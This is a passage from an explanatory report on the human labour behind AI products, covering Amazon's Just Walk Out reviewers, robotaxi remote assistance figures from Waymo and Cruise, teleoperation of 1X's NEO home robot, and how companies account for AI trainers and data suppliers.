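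In May 2023, The Information reported that Amazon's team in India for Just Walk Out had more than 1,000 people in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the model and checked some transactions. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, according to The Information's reporter Theo Wayt, quoted in Retail Insight Network's *Just Walk Out is a dud* (2024). Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50.

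Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged that they labelled footage and validated some transactions. Hardly anyone took notice, which Wayt later suggested was because people were still too amazed by the new chatbots to be sceptical about anything called AI.

### How the story changed

The story resurfaced in April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its American supermarkets. Gizmodo wrote that over 1,000 workers in India had been "watching and labeling videos to ensure accurate checkouts", and that sentence went viral. The full article, which Quartz also ran, added that the cashiers had merely moved off-site and "watched you as you shopped".

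The Information had not reported that workers watched shoppers live, and its article gives reason to doubt that they did. According to the article, receipts often took hours to arrive, largely because workers were rewatching the videos. That delay fits people working through a queue of recordings much better than live watching, since workers who followed shoppers live could have had the bill ready at the door.

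Within weeks, the educational publisher McGraw Hill (2024) was telling students that more than 1,000 remote cashiers had rung up many of the transactions "instead of a fancy AI algorithm". It also said that Amazon had revealed this when announcing the withdrawal, but the figure came from a report that Amazon had disputed a year earlier.

The meaning of the 700 figure also changed. The original figure was 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but a news report reposted on an Ohio State University website said that the team in India had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales. If 350 of those sales each needed two reviews, there would be 700 reviews, but people would have looked at only 35% of sales. The original wording fits any share up to 70%, so it doesn't establish the 30% automation rate that many readers took from it.

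### Amazon's replies

Amazon (2024) responded that its staff label and annotate shopping data, both real and AI-generated, and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". A spokesperson told Entrepreneur that annotation was these workers' primary role. Jon Jenkins, the vice-president in charge of the product, also acknowledged in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that in "a small percentage of cases" the team, which he put at "way less than 1,000" people, helped make sure that automatically generated receipts were accurate.

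Jenkins was less careful in remarks reported in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* (2024), where he said that claims of extensive human intervention, including the estimate of 1,000 employees, had "no factual basis". Even if the estimate was too high, that is hard to reconcile with Amazon's earlier acknowledgement that people in India did both kinds of work. The two staff numbers needn't conflict, though, because The Information's was for mid-2022 and Jenkins spoke nearly two years later.

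Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest account in an interview with Del Rey (2024) for Fortune, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. The table sorts the work he described by purpose.

| Work | When people do it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling recorded visits to show who took what | Not while the system is producing the receipt | Training data collection |
| Checking a visit when the software's confidence is low | Before the shopper gets the receipt | Live service work |
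| Checking a small sample of visits to measure accuracy | Before the shopper gets the receipt | Audit |

Kumar gave a good reason for the audit when he said the system "can't audit itself". He also said that his team looked at visits the software had scored close to the confidence threshold, to find out what would have raised the score. Labels from those visits should be useful because they cover cases that are hard for the model. But only the wider sample could reveal mistakes the model made with high confidence.

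### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that people in India labelled video for training and also checked some receipts as part of the live service. The claims that the AI was fake and that the workers were only training it are therefore both inaccurate.

A worker who checks a recording before the receipt goes out is completing the customer's purchase, just as the evening reviewer of the lunch receipt was completing the employee's expense claim. Amazon's denial about live video doesn't change this. The denial is a fair answer to Gizmodo, but The Information's report didn't depend on live viewing.

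The main disagreement is over how much of the work went into producing receipts and how much into training the algorithms. When Del Rey asked about the 700, Kumar said that it sounded high and probably combined the two. In the early days of the large stores, he said, Amazon had annotated a significant portion of visits to teach its algorithms, separately from producing receipts. If most of the 700 were reviews of this kind, the figure mainly reflects a large training effort at the start of a new product, and it should have fallen quickly.

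Amazon's target gives some reason to doubt that. A team collecting training data would normally aim for a certain number of labels or level of accuracy. A limit per 1,000 sales makes more sense for a cost that recurs with every sale. But a manager might also set a labelling budget this way, so the target is only weak evidence.

Amazon has not published how many of the 700 reviews took place before the shopper got a receipt, or how that number changed. Kumar told Del Rey that the percentage of receipts people reviewed in 2024 was small, but declined to give the figure. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Amazon's statement that the share of sales needing review had declined since 2022. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. A decline is plausible, but without an error rate and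 figures for each type of shop, it could have several causes besides learning.

### Smaller baskets and fewer checks

One of those causes is the size of the shop. In April 2024 Amazon was removing the system from its large American stores and expanding it in stadiums, airports and hospitals, where people buy little per visit. Amazon says other companies' shops used it for 17.7 million visits and 36.7 million items in a year, which is about two items per visit. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon Just Walk Out solution rethink shows why context matters so much* dates the item count to the year ending in May 2025.

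Suppose the software cannot confidently identify 1% of the items people pick up, and any visit that includes such an item goes to a reviewer. A supermarket trip with 30 items then has a 26% chance of needing review. With two items, the chance is 2%, or 20 visits in every 1,000, which is the lower end of Amazon's old target. A company could therefore cut its review rate from 26% to 2% by changing its customers, without improving its model.

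Small shops may also be easier for the system to learn. Jenkins told Forrester that they needed little or no human intervention, especially where many of them arranged their shelves in almost the same way. A completely new type of shop sometimes needed manual work at the start, for example to teach the system to distinguish two similar cans on the same shelf. This is consistent with a system that learns, where human work would be concentrated at each launch and fall afterwards, but Jenkins gave no figures.

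The retreat from supermarkets is weak evidence that the system had failed to learn, although many people read it that way. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) cites experts who thought Amazon had found that the system was improving too slowly to justify its cost. Kumar gave other reasons. People on a big shopping trip want to see a running total, which Just Walk Out couldn't show. The cost of its equipment also rises with the area of the shop, whereas the cost of the smart trolleys that replaced it rises only with the number of shoppers. Amazon had an interest in giving these explanations, but they would apply even if the software never needed human help.

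An Amazon spokesman gave another reason, saying that the company was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh stores, which would have required significant retraining. If so, the labels from the old layout had lost part of their value, and some of the human work had to start again.

Amazon replaced the software later in 2024. The earlier system used a chain of models to determine in turn whether a shopper had touched a product, which product it was, how many the shopper took and whether any were put back. Jenkins told VentureBeat that the chain was "slower, less accurate, and more costly" than the new single model, which uses all the sensor data to produce the whole receipt. VentureBeat reported that the change reduced receipt delays. It may well have reduced human checks too, since a more accurate model has fewer doubtful cases, but Amazon hasn't published review rates from before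 and after the change.

In January 2026, Amazon decided to close all its remaining Go and Fresh shops, which according to Fortune (2026) numbered 15 Go and 57 Fresh. Amazon said that they lacked "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. It still sells the technology to other companies, which use it in more than 360 locations in five countries, up from about 140 in April 2024. The technology also runs in the break rooms of more than 40 Amazon warehouses. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another new site in September 2026.

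Some of these locations identify goods with radio tags instead of cameras. Shops that sell clothing attach the tags to the garments, and a gate reads them as the customer leaves. This could reduce the need for people to watch and label video, again without any improvement in the vision model.

The number of people the system now needs depends almost entirely on its review rate, which is unpublished. If each of the 17.7 million visits was a sale and each review took five minutes, 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, the upper end of the old target, would require about 38 full-time employees, and 700 per 1,000 would require about 540.

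### Facebook M and Builder.ai

Amazon's trouble arose partly because shoppers didn't know that people were involved. Facebook avoided this with M, an assistant it began testing in its Messenger app in 2015, by saying openly that people trained and supervised it. The company called these workers trainers, but much of their work was completing live requests that the software couldn't handle.

Facebook closed M in 2018 without ever offering the full assistant to most of its users. It had avoided deceiving users by telling them about the trainers, but the task was still hard because M accepted an enormous variety of requests. Kelley's calendar program had a much easier job because its users talked only about calendars. An assistant that will try to arrange almost anything keeps getting new kinds of requests, and a person may have to handle each one.

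The press made the opposite mistake with Builder.ai, reporting that people had posed as its AI, which former employees deny. The company sold software development with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, and it collapsed in 2025. Headlines around the world then claimed that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Xataka On's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI* made this claim, citing a post on X.

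Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, had also repeated the claim. He published a correction in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) after speaking to several former Builder.ai engineers. They told him that the story was untrue, as he explains in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. The company had built a program that generated code using Claude, Anthropic's language model, and similar models.

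The claim that 700 people posed as a chatbot is very probably false. The engineers had seen the product from the inside, and Orosz had to admit a mistake to publish what they told him. They may have wanted to defend their own work, but their account is still much better evidence than a post on X.

Builder.ai's documented problems were financial. The lender Viola Credit seized $37 million from the company's accounts after it defaulted on a $50 million loan, and Builder.ai could no longer pay its staff. Xataka On also cites a Bloomberg report that the company had inflated its sales through simulated business with an Indian firm, VerSe Innovation.

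The correction doesn't establish how much human work went into each app. A company can have a real code generator and still need many developers to finish the code it produces. Finding out whether Builder.ai was learning would require comparing the hours developers spent on similar apps in different years.

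## Operating figures from robotaxis and home robots

Human work is easier to compare across years when a product repeats one measurable job, as a taxi does. Robotaxi companies count every mile and ride, and Waymo and Cruise have both published figures on the remote workers who help their cars. Companies that sell home robots have published much less, although their remote workers may do entire chores.

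### How a driverless car asks for help

In remote assistance, a distant worker advises a vehicle that controls its own movement. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the workers who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. In teleoperation, the worker controls the vehicle directly.

When the software in a car run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of agents. The system assigns the request to an agent with the right certification, who might suggest a path around the obstacle and then returns to the pool. An answer takes seconds, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. The software can follow, delay or reject the advice. Waymo said in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve the "vast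 majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers.

In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested that it rejoin the road, and the car did so.

Teleoperation depends much more on a fast connection than giving advice does. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds between a car and an American agent, and 250 milliseconds for an agent abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver abroad would see the road with that delay, and the car would travel another three metres before the driver's command arrived. Advice about which lane to take stays useful for longer, and the car can check it before moving.

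Tesla's remote workers normally give advice or simple commands, but as a last resort they can drive the car themselves. They can take over only when it is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

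Some critics think the distinction makes the companies look better than they should. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) noted in letters to the companies that driving a car can be hard to tell apart from giving its software specific directions. Koopman (2026) goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that all robotaxis have remote drivers. The distinction matters for safety, but both are live service work because a person spends time on the customer's current ride.

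The companies say their vehicles stay safe without remote help. If nobody responds when an Aurora truck requests help, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and a Waymo car that loses its connection looks for a place to pull over. But passengers in a car that has pulled over still need to reach their destination. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it will make fewer cars available if its remote workers are too busy, so a shortage of workers can limit how many rides it sells.

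The workers' answers may also train the software. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that plans reviewed by its agents "can become high-confidence training data". Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. Neither company reported how many answers are used for training. Some answers would make poor labels. For example, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

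### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo published the clearest figures so far on remote assistance. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, supporting a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week the vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

These figures give one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 706,000 minutes. That is about 1.8 agent-minutes for each of the 400,000 rides. This is an upper limit on the time agents spent helping, because it includes time spent waiting for requests.

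Some of those minutes go to work unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. A specialist team also responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. The figure excludes mechanics, cleaners and other local staff, who Waymo says far outnumber the agents. In the labour identity, 1.8 minutes is therefore an upper limit on human minutes per task for remote agents only.

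The figures rule out people secretly driving the cars. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,590 of them would be on the road at any moment, far too many for Waymo's 70 or so remote agents to drive. Even if every agent were always helping one car, that would cover only about 4% of driving time. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* also concludes that the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input.

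A single month's figures can't show whether the system is improving, though, because Waymo might have needed twice as much help per ride a year earlier, or half as much.

The number of agents on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. Keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. Seventy seats would need about 294 full-time agents, or one for every ten vehicles. A company could truthfully report 43 vehicles per agent on duty or ten per agent employed, so two companies with the same staffing could publish very different ratios.

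### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, grounded its fleet after a violent collision. A month later, in late 2023, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* recounts that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded on the discussion site Hacker News that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. The company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

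These figures are reasonably consistent. If the cars averaged 10 to 15 miles per hour, sessions would have lasted about 20 to 70 seconds. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, which leaves some spare capacity for when several cars need help at once.

Vogt thought the rate was already low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". He added that human review was useful in certain situations. His cost argument is convincing for a fleet like Cruise's. An ordinary taxi needs one driver while it is on the road, whereas Cruise needed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Halving the number of assistants would have saved only about 3% of a driver's time per car.

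Cruise also had more to save outside remote assistance. At 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, a fleet of 100 cars would need 150 workers. Keeping five to seven remote assistants on duty would take fewer than 30 full-time employees, even if the cars ran day and night. A manager trying to cut costs would probably start with the more than 120 people doing other work.

Cruise's software could therefore have been improving even if the assistance rate stayed flat, since the company could have used better software to enter harder streets or make fewer errors. But this would also have been a convenient explanation if Cruise had been unable to reduce the rate, and Vogt gave no earlier figures that could show which was true.

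### Why the two companies' figures don't match up

Waymo and Cruise published mostly different measures.

| Measure | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations workers per vehicle | 1.5 | Not published |
| Vehicles per remote assistant on duty | 15–20 | About 43 |
| Distance between sessions | 4–5 miles | Not published |
| Share of driving time with assistance | 2–4% | Not published |
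| Assistant time per ride, including idle time | Not published | At most about 1.8 minutes |

The only measure available for both Waymo and Cruise is vehicles per assistant. Waymo's ratio is more than twice Cruise's, but it counts the whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, including cars that are charging, being cleaned or waiting in a depot. Cruise's probably counts only cars on the road, since parked cars rarely need advice. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,590 would be on the road at once, or 23 per assistant, only slightly more than Cruise. If they averaged 10 miles per hour, more cars would have to be out at once to cover the same distance, and the ratio would be 34.

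Regulation can also set the ratio of operators to vehicles. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though it has since loosened the rule. If a Chinese company then went from three cars per operator to ten, its software might already have been good enough for ten before the rule changed.

The number of sessions depends on when the software requests help. Cruise said its cars often started a session before it was certain they would need help. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when they can confidently proceed. If most requests resolve themselves within seconds, Waymo could remove many of them by having the software wait slightly longer before sending them. Requests per mile would fall sharply, but the cars would drive no better and the agents would have only slightly less work.

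Waymo's figures don't show that its cars request help less often than Cruise's did. At Cruise's rate of one request every four to five miles, Waymo's fleet would generate 4,800 to 6,000 requests an hour. Seventy agents could handle that many if each request took about 40 to 50 seconds, and Waymo says its interactions typically last seconds.

Staff time per mile is a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on parked cars or on what counts as a session. Waymo's agents were on duty for about 11 seconds per mile. If Cruise's ratio counted only cars on the road, and those cars averaged 10 to 15 miles per hour, its assistants were on duty for 12 to 24 seconds per mile. Waymo in 2026 probably used less remote labour per mile than Cruise in 2023, but the difference could be small. It might also come from easier roads or a larger pool of agents. A larger pool needs proportionally less spare capacity,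 because requests from thousands of cars arrive more evenly than requests from hundreds.

### Seven companies and one unanswered question

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote workers to each of seven companies developing self-driving vehicles. In one, he asked how often the vehicles used remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles used remote assistance, according to his office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

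| Company | Reply on how often workers intervene | Related information it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" | All its remote workers are in the United States |
| May Mobility | Confidential, and could mislead | The rate keeps changing as the technology improves |
| Motional | Gave no rate | Unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of interactions to 6% |
| Nuro | Withheld details on security, privacy and commercial grounds | Its software handles the "vast majority" of driving scenarios alone |
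| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets | Workers help only when the car or a rider asks |
| Waymo | Confidential | Requests per mile have "materially reduced" over time |
| Zoox | Gave no rate | Remote workers act only after the car sends a request |

May Mobility has a point that comparisons can be misleading, as the figures from Waymo and Cruise show. But that is no reason for a company not to publish how its own rate has changed over several years, measured the same way each time.

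Waymo gave a different reason for considering the number of requests unimportant. It said its cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo could have met the objection by answering that question. Waymo has data on its requests, because it tracks their frequency by city and time of day to plan staffing.

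Waymo argued for keeping the data secret because it would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress". This suggests that Waymo regards the data as good evidence of how fast its software is improving. The company may have a legitimate interest in hiding that from rivals, but without the data, investors and the public must take its claim of progress on trust.

Motional came closest to publishing a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car get around unusual static obstacles. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. This is plausible evidence that the software got better at one task, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall.

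Suppose Motional's cars made 1,000 requests a month in 2022, 900 of them about static obstacles. If the 900 fell to six and the other 100 stayed the same, static obstacles would make up about 6% of requests, and the total would have fallen by almost 90%. But static obstacles would also make up 6% if the 900 hadn't changed and other requests had risen from 100 to 14,100. Motional's explanation makes the first case more likely, but confirming it would require the totals and the miles driven. According to Markey's report, Motional's vehicles also typically operate with a person on board to supervise, and counts of remote interactions don't include that person's work.

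In his letter to Waymo, Markey also questioned the company's older public disengagement figures. In 2021, Reuters reported that an anonymous former remote worker at Waymo had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. At that rate, one person working 250 days a year would intervene 7,500 times. Waymo publicly reported only 21 disengagements in 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

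Markey's office said the reason for this gap was unclear. The two figures probably count different events. Official disengagement reports generally cover cases where a test car leaves autonomous mode, while a car that receives remote advice stays in it. The worker may also have supported cars outside the area or period that the official figure covers. If either explanation is right, Waymo's report could be accurate and still provide almost no information about how often people helped, so a low disengagement count is poor evidence that they rarely did.

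When Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the replies on 31 March, it said he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote workers. He was also preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements". If these covered interventions per mile, the reported data could supply the missing trend.

### Waymo's growth since February

Waymo has expanded quickly since it published its figures. In February, it served six US cities. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September and that it keeps exact fleet sizes secret. Waymo has apparently not published a newer count of its agents either.

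Without that count, the growth in rides is weak evidence of learning. If Waymo had reached the four million trips a month in Herger's headline, that would be about 920,000 rides a week, more than twice February's number. At 1.8 agent-minutes per ride, it would have needed about 160 agents on duty. A count of 100 would suggest that each ride needed less remote labour, and a count of 200 that it needed more.

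Even a higher figure wouldn't show that the software had stopped improving, because new markets tend to raise the human share at first. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations as the company expanded to more cities. Waymo would have to publish agent-minutes per ride for each city to show whether its cars need less help in the cities it already served.

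Waymo told Markey that requests for help don't grow in proportion to miles, and that it expects the rate per mile to keep falling. This fits learning-curve theory, which predicts that as a system learns, total human work still rises but more slowly than the service. However, Waymo would want lawmakers to believe this, and easier roads or a change in when the cars request help could produce the same pattern.

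A lower rate of help requests counts as learning only if the cars don't make more mistakes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. Reports of violations had continued after the fix. A car that passes a stopped bus without asking for help doesn't raise the request rate, even though it needed help. The investigation concerns one kind of error and doesn't show that Waymo's driving has become worse overall. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over its first 127 million autonomous miles, but that average doesn't show whether the software has learned to stop for school buses.

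### A home robot with a remote operator

A robotaxi receives occasional advice, but a person may control a home robot for an entire chore. The best-known robot of this kind is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, the company planned to ship the first orders to homes in 2026, and customers could buy early access for $20,000 or rent the robot for $499 a month.

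1X was open about its use of remote operators. Owners could schedule one for any chore that NEO didn't know, which would help the robot learn "while getting the job done", as The Robot Report put it. NEO was supposed to open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. But Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* reported that 1X's operators, all based in the United States, would do most tasks at launch, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing autonomously.

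When an operator uses NEO to fold an owner's laundry, 1X also gets a recorded demonstration that it can use for training. This lets 1X collect demonstrations in many different homes while customers pay part of the cost. That variety should be valuable, since experiments have found that robots learn more from new places and objects than from extra examples of familiar ones.

The arrangement is less suited to collecting corrections, which in the robot experiments were often more useful than ordinary demonstrations. 1X would get more corrections if NEO attempted the chore and the operator took over only when it failed. But the owner would have to put up with more failed attempts and perhaps more broken glasses.

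NEO's labour cost is also much higher than Waymo's. A Waymo ride takes at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, while an hour of teleoperated housework takes at least an hour of an operator's. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 rental pays for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, and leaves nothing to cover the robot itself. Selling NEO with unlimited teleoperation would therefore lose money on any customer who used it heavily.

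This gives 1X a strong reason to make the robot autonomous, but the company could also control the cost without the robot learning anything. Owners schedule operators in advance, so 1X could offer fewer appointments or charge extra for them. Operator hours per robot would then fall because customers were getting less done.

### Whether NEO has become more autonomous

In a press release about its "World Model", software that generates NEO's actions, 1X announced that the robot was starting to learn on its own and claimed it could now "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios". The number of scenarios is a poor measure of autonomy, because a robot can attempt thousands of tasks and fail at most of them.

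The only reported reduction in human help comes from a weak source. An article on the website Live in the Future cites another site's April 2026 review, which said that a January software update had reduced interventions without ending them. The size of the reduction and the tasks involved are unknown. The article also says that 1X records every teleoperated session and uses it for training. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how much the robot learned from the recordings.

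By July, 1X had shown improved hands for NEO that could screw in light bulbs and pick grapes. But *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), on the Chinese site IT168, cites WIRED magazine's finding that engineers had programmed some of the demonstrated actions in advance or controlled them remotely. It also says that 1X lets AI handle some tasks while remote operators cover the rest. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged that NEO's hardware was impressive but that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Better hands may make NEO more useful even if its software doesn't improve, because remote operators can use them too.

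In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*). 1X has apparently released neither a success rate nor the share of chores that NEO completes without an operator. NEO may have improved at particular tasks, but if its autonomy had grown substantially over the year, there should have been at least one published success rate.

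It may also be too early for NEO to have improved much from work in customers' homes. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X had begun full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. Any improvement before those deliveries would have to come mainly from 1X's own testing and training, not from chores that operators did for paying customers.

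## Company accounts and the trainers behind large language models

1X hasn't published how often its operators control NEO, but it has to pay them and record the cost in its accounts. Any company that relies on people has to do the same, and which expense line it uses can change how profitable its product looks.

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts the cost of revenue, which is the amount the company spent to deliver what customers bought. The remainder is gross profit, and gross profit divided by revenue is the gross margin. The company then subtracts research and development (R&D), marketing and administration to reach its operating profit or loss.

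Pay for live service work normally belongs in cost of revenue. If a remote worker enters every drive-thru order, the worker's pay is part of the cost of each order. Pay for collecting training data normally belongs in R&D, because the work produces a later version of the model. Some workers do both, and their employer has to decide how to split their pay. When one correction both serves a customer and trains a model, the expense fits better in cost of revenue, since the company would have to pay for the correction even if it never trained another model.

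### Moving the same workers

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year in revenue and pays $3 million to remote workers who complete customers' requests. The table shows its income statement with their pay recorded in each place.

| $ million | Workers in cost of revenue | Workers in R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of revenue: computing | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of revenue: remote workers | 3 | 0 |
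| Gross profit | 5 | 8 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 80% |
| R&D: engineers | 4 | 4 |
| R&D: remote workers | 0 | 3 |
| Marketing and administration | 2 | 2 |
| Operating loss | 1 | 1 |

Either way, the company employs the same people and loses $1 million. But with a gross margin of 80%, it appears to sell software that costs little to supply to one more customer, while at 50% every sale appears to require a good deal of work. Managers may misclassify these costs unintentionally because they sincerely think of people who correct requests all day as trainers.

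Now suppose sales quadruple to $40 million and the model doesn't improve. Computing for customers costs $8 million, the workers cost $12 million, and the correct gross margin is still 50%. If the company counts the workers in R&D, the margin stays at 80%, but R&D rises from $7 million to $16 million even though the company has no more engineers than before. R&D can also rise because a company is investing in better models, so an investor would have to ask who the additional people are.

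At the first firm in the theory above, live service work grew by a third while tasks quadrupled. If the model here had instead improved that much, the workers would cost $4 million and the correct gross margin would rise to 70%.

A rising gross margin can therefore be a sign of learning, but it measures money rather than working time. Halving the workers' wages, for instance by moving the work abroad, would raise the original company's margin from 50% to 65% without reducing the hours worked. Work that a customer's own staff take over disappears from the supplier's accounts, as it did when Presto passed difficult orders to restaurant employees.

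### Revenue per employee

Some investors also divide revenue by the number of employees, reasoning that a company whose software does the work needs few people. This ratio means very little for a company that relies on contractors. Surge AI, an American company that sells training data to AI developers, took in more than $1 billion in 2024 with 110 employees, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Its rival Scale AI took in $870 million with more than 1,000. That is over $9 million per employee at Surge and less than $900,000 at Scale.

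Neither figure includes the contractors who write and rate answers for these companies. If Surge's revenue was $1.2 billion and it paid half of that to annotators at $40 an hour, it paid for 15 million hours of work, equivalent to about 7,800 full-time workers. Counting them would make revenue per worker fall to around $150,000.

Revenue per employee also depends on the workers' legal status. Plaintiffs in several US lawsuits accuse Scale of misclassifying workers as contractors, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP. If courts agreed, Scale's revenue per employee could fall sharply without any change in who does the work.

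### The companies that supply trainers

Developers of large language models buy much of their human data from suppliers, which recruit trainers and check their work. Most of the figures in the table come from press reports and leaked documents, and the figures for Surge and Scale are almost two years old.

| Supplier | Revenue | Workforce | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1 billion to $1.2 billion in 2024 | 110 employees, plus contractors | Include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic |
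| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | More than 1,000 employees, plus contractors | Include Microsoft and the US Defense Department |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | A network of more than five million people | Makers of AI models supply 91% of revenue |

The lower revenue figure for Surge matches a Reuters report summarised in OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*. The higher figure comes from *Surge AI*, an online encyclopedia entry that also lists the company's customers.

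The best recent figures are Mercor's. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025. The figures imply revenue of about $360 million for 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was therefore more than three times the 2025 half-year average. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the top customers.

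This is gross revenue, the full amount that customers pay. Mercor pays about two thirds of it to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor counts the contractors' pay as cost of revenue because their work is the product it sells. OpenAI would normally count the cost of the same hours as R&D, so a data supplier's low margin is not evidence of whether its customers' models are learning.

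Mercor's chief executive describes more than five million experts in its network as "getting paid to train frontier AI models" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announces a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. If two thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026, about $410 million, were divided among five million people, each would have earned $82 in six months, or $164 if there were half as many. At $30 to $50 an hour, $410 million would pay for about 8,500 to 14,000 people working full time over those six months. Most people in the network must therefore do little paid work or none.

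Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. This does not show that Mercor depends more on AI than on people, because salaries normally exclude payments to contractors, which are Mercor's largest cost.

Suppliers can lose large customers quickly. OpenAI stopped using Scale after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025, according to TBPN Digest, although AFP still listed OpenAI as a client that October. Meta then suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) mentions this loss in its headline. One supplier's growth may therefore come only from work that another has lost.

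That can't explain the growth in 2026, though, because AI developers were clearly spending more on trainers overall. Mercor's sales in June would come to $2 billion over a full year. The Information also reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, was earning revenue from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, up from no more than $10 million a year earlier. Together, these figures are more than three times Scale's revenue in 2024 and approach the $3.8 billion that the entire data-labelling market was worth that year, according to the consultancy Grand View Research, cited by Dawn.

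### From cents per task to lawyers and doctors

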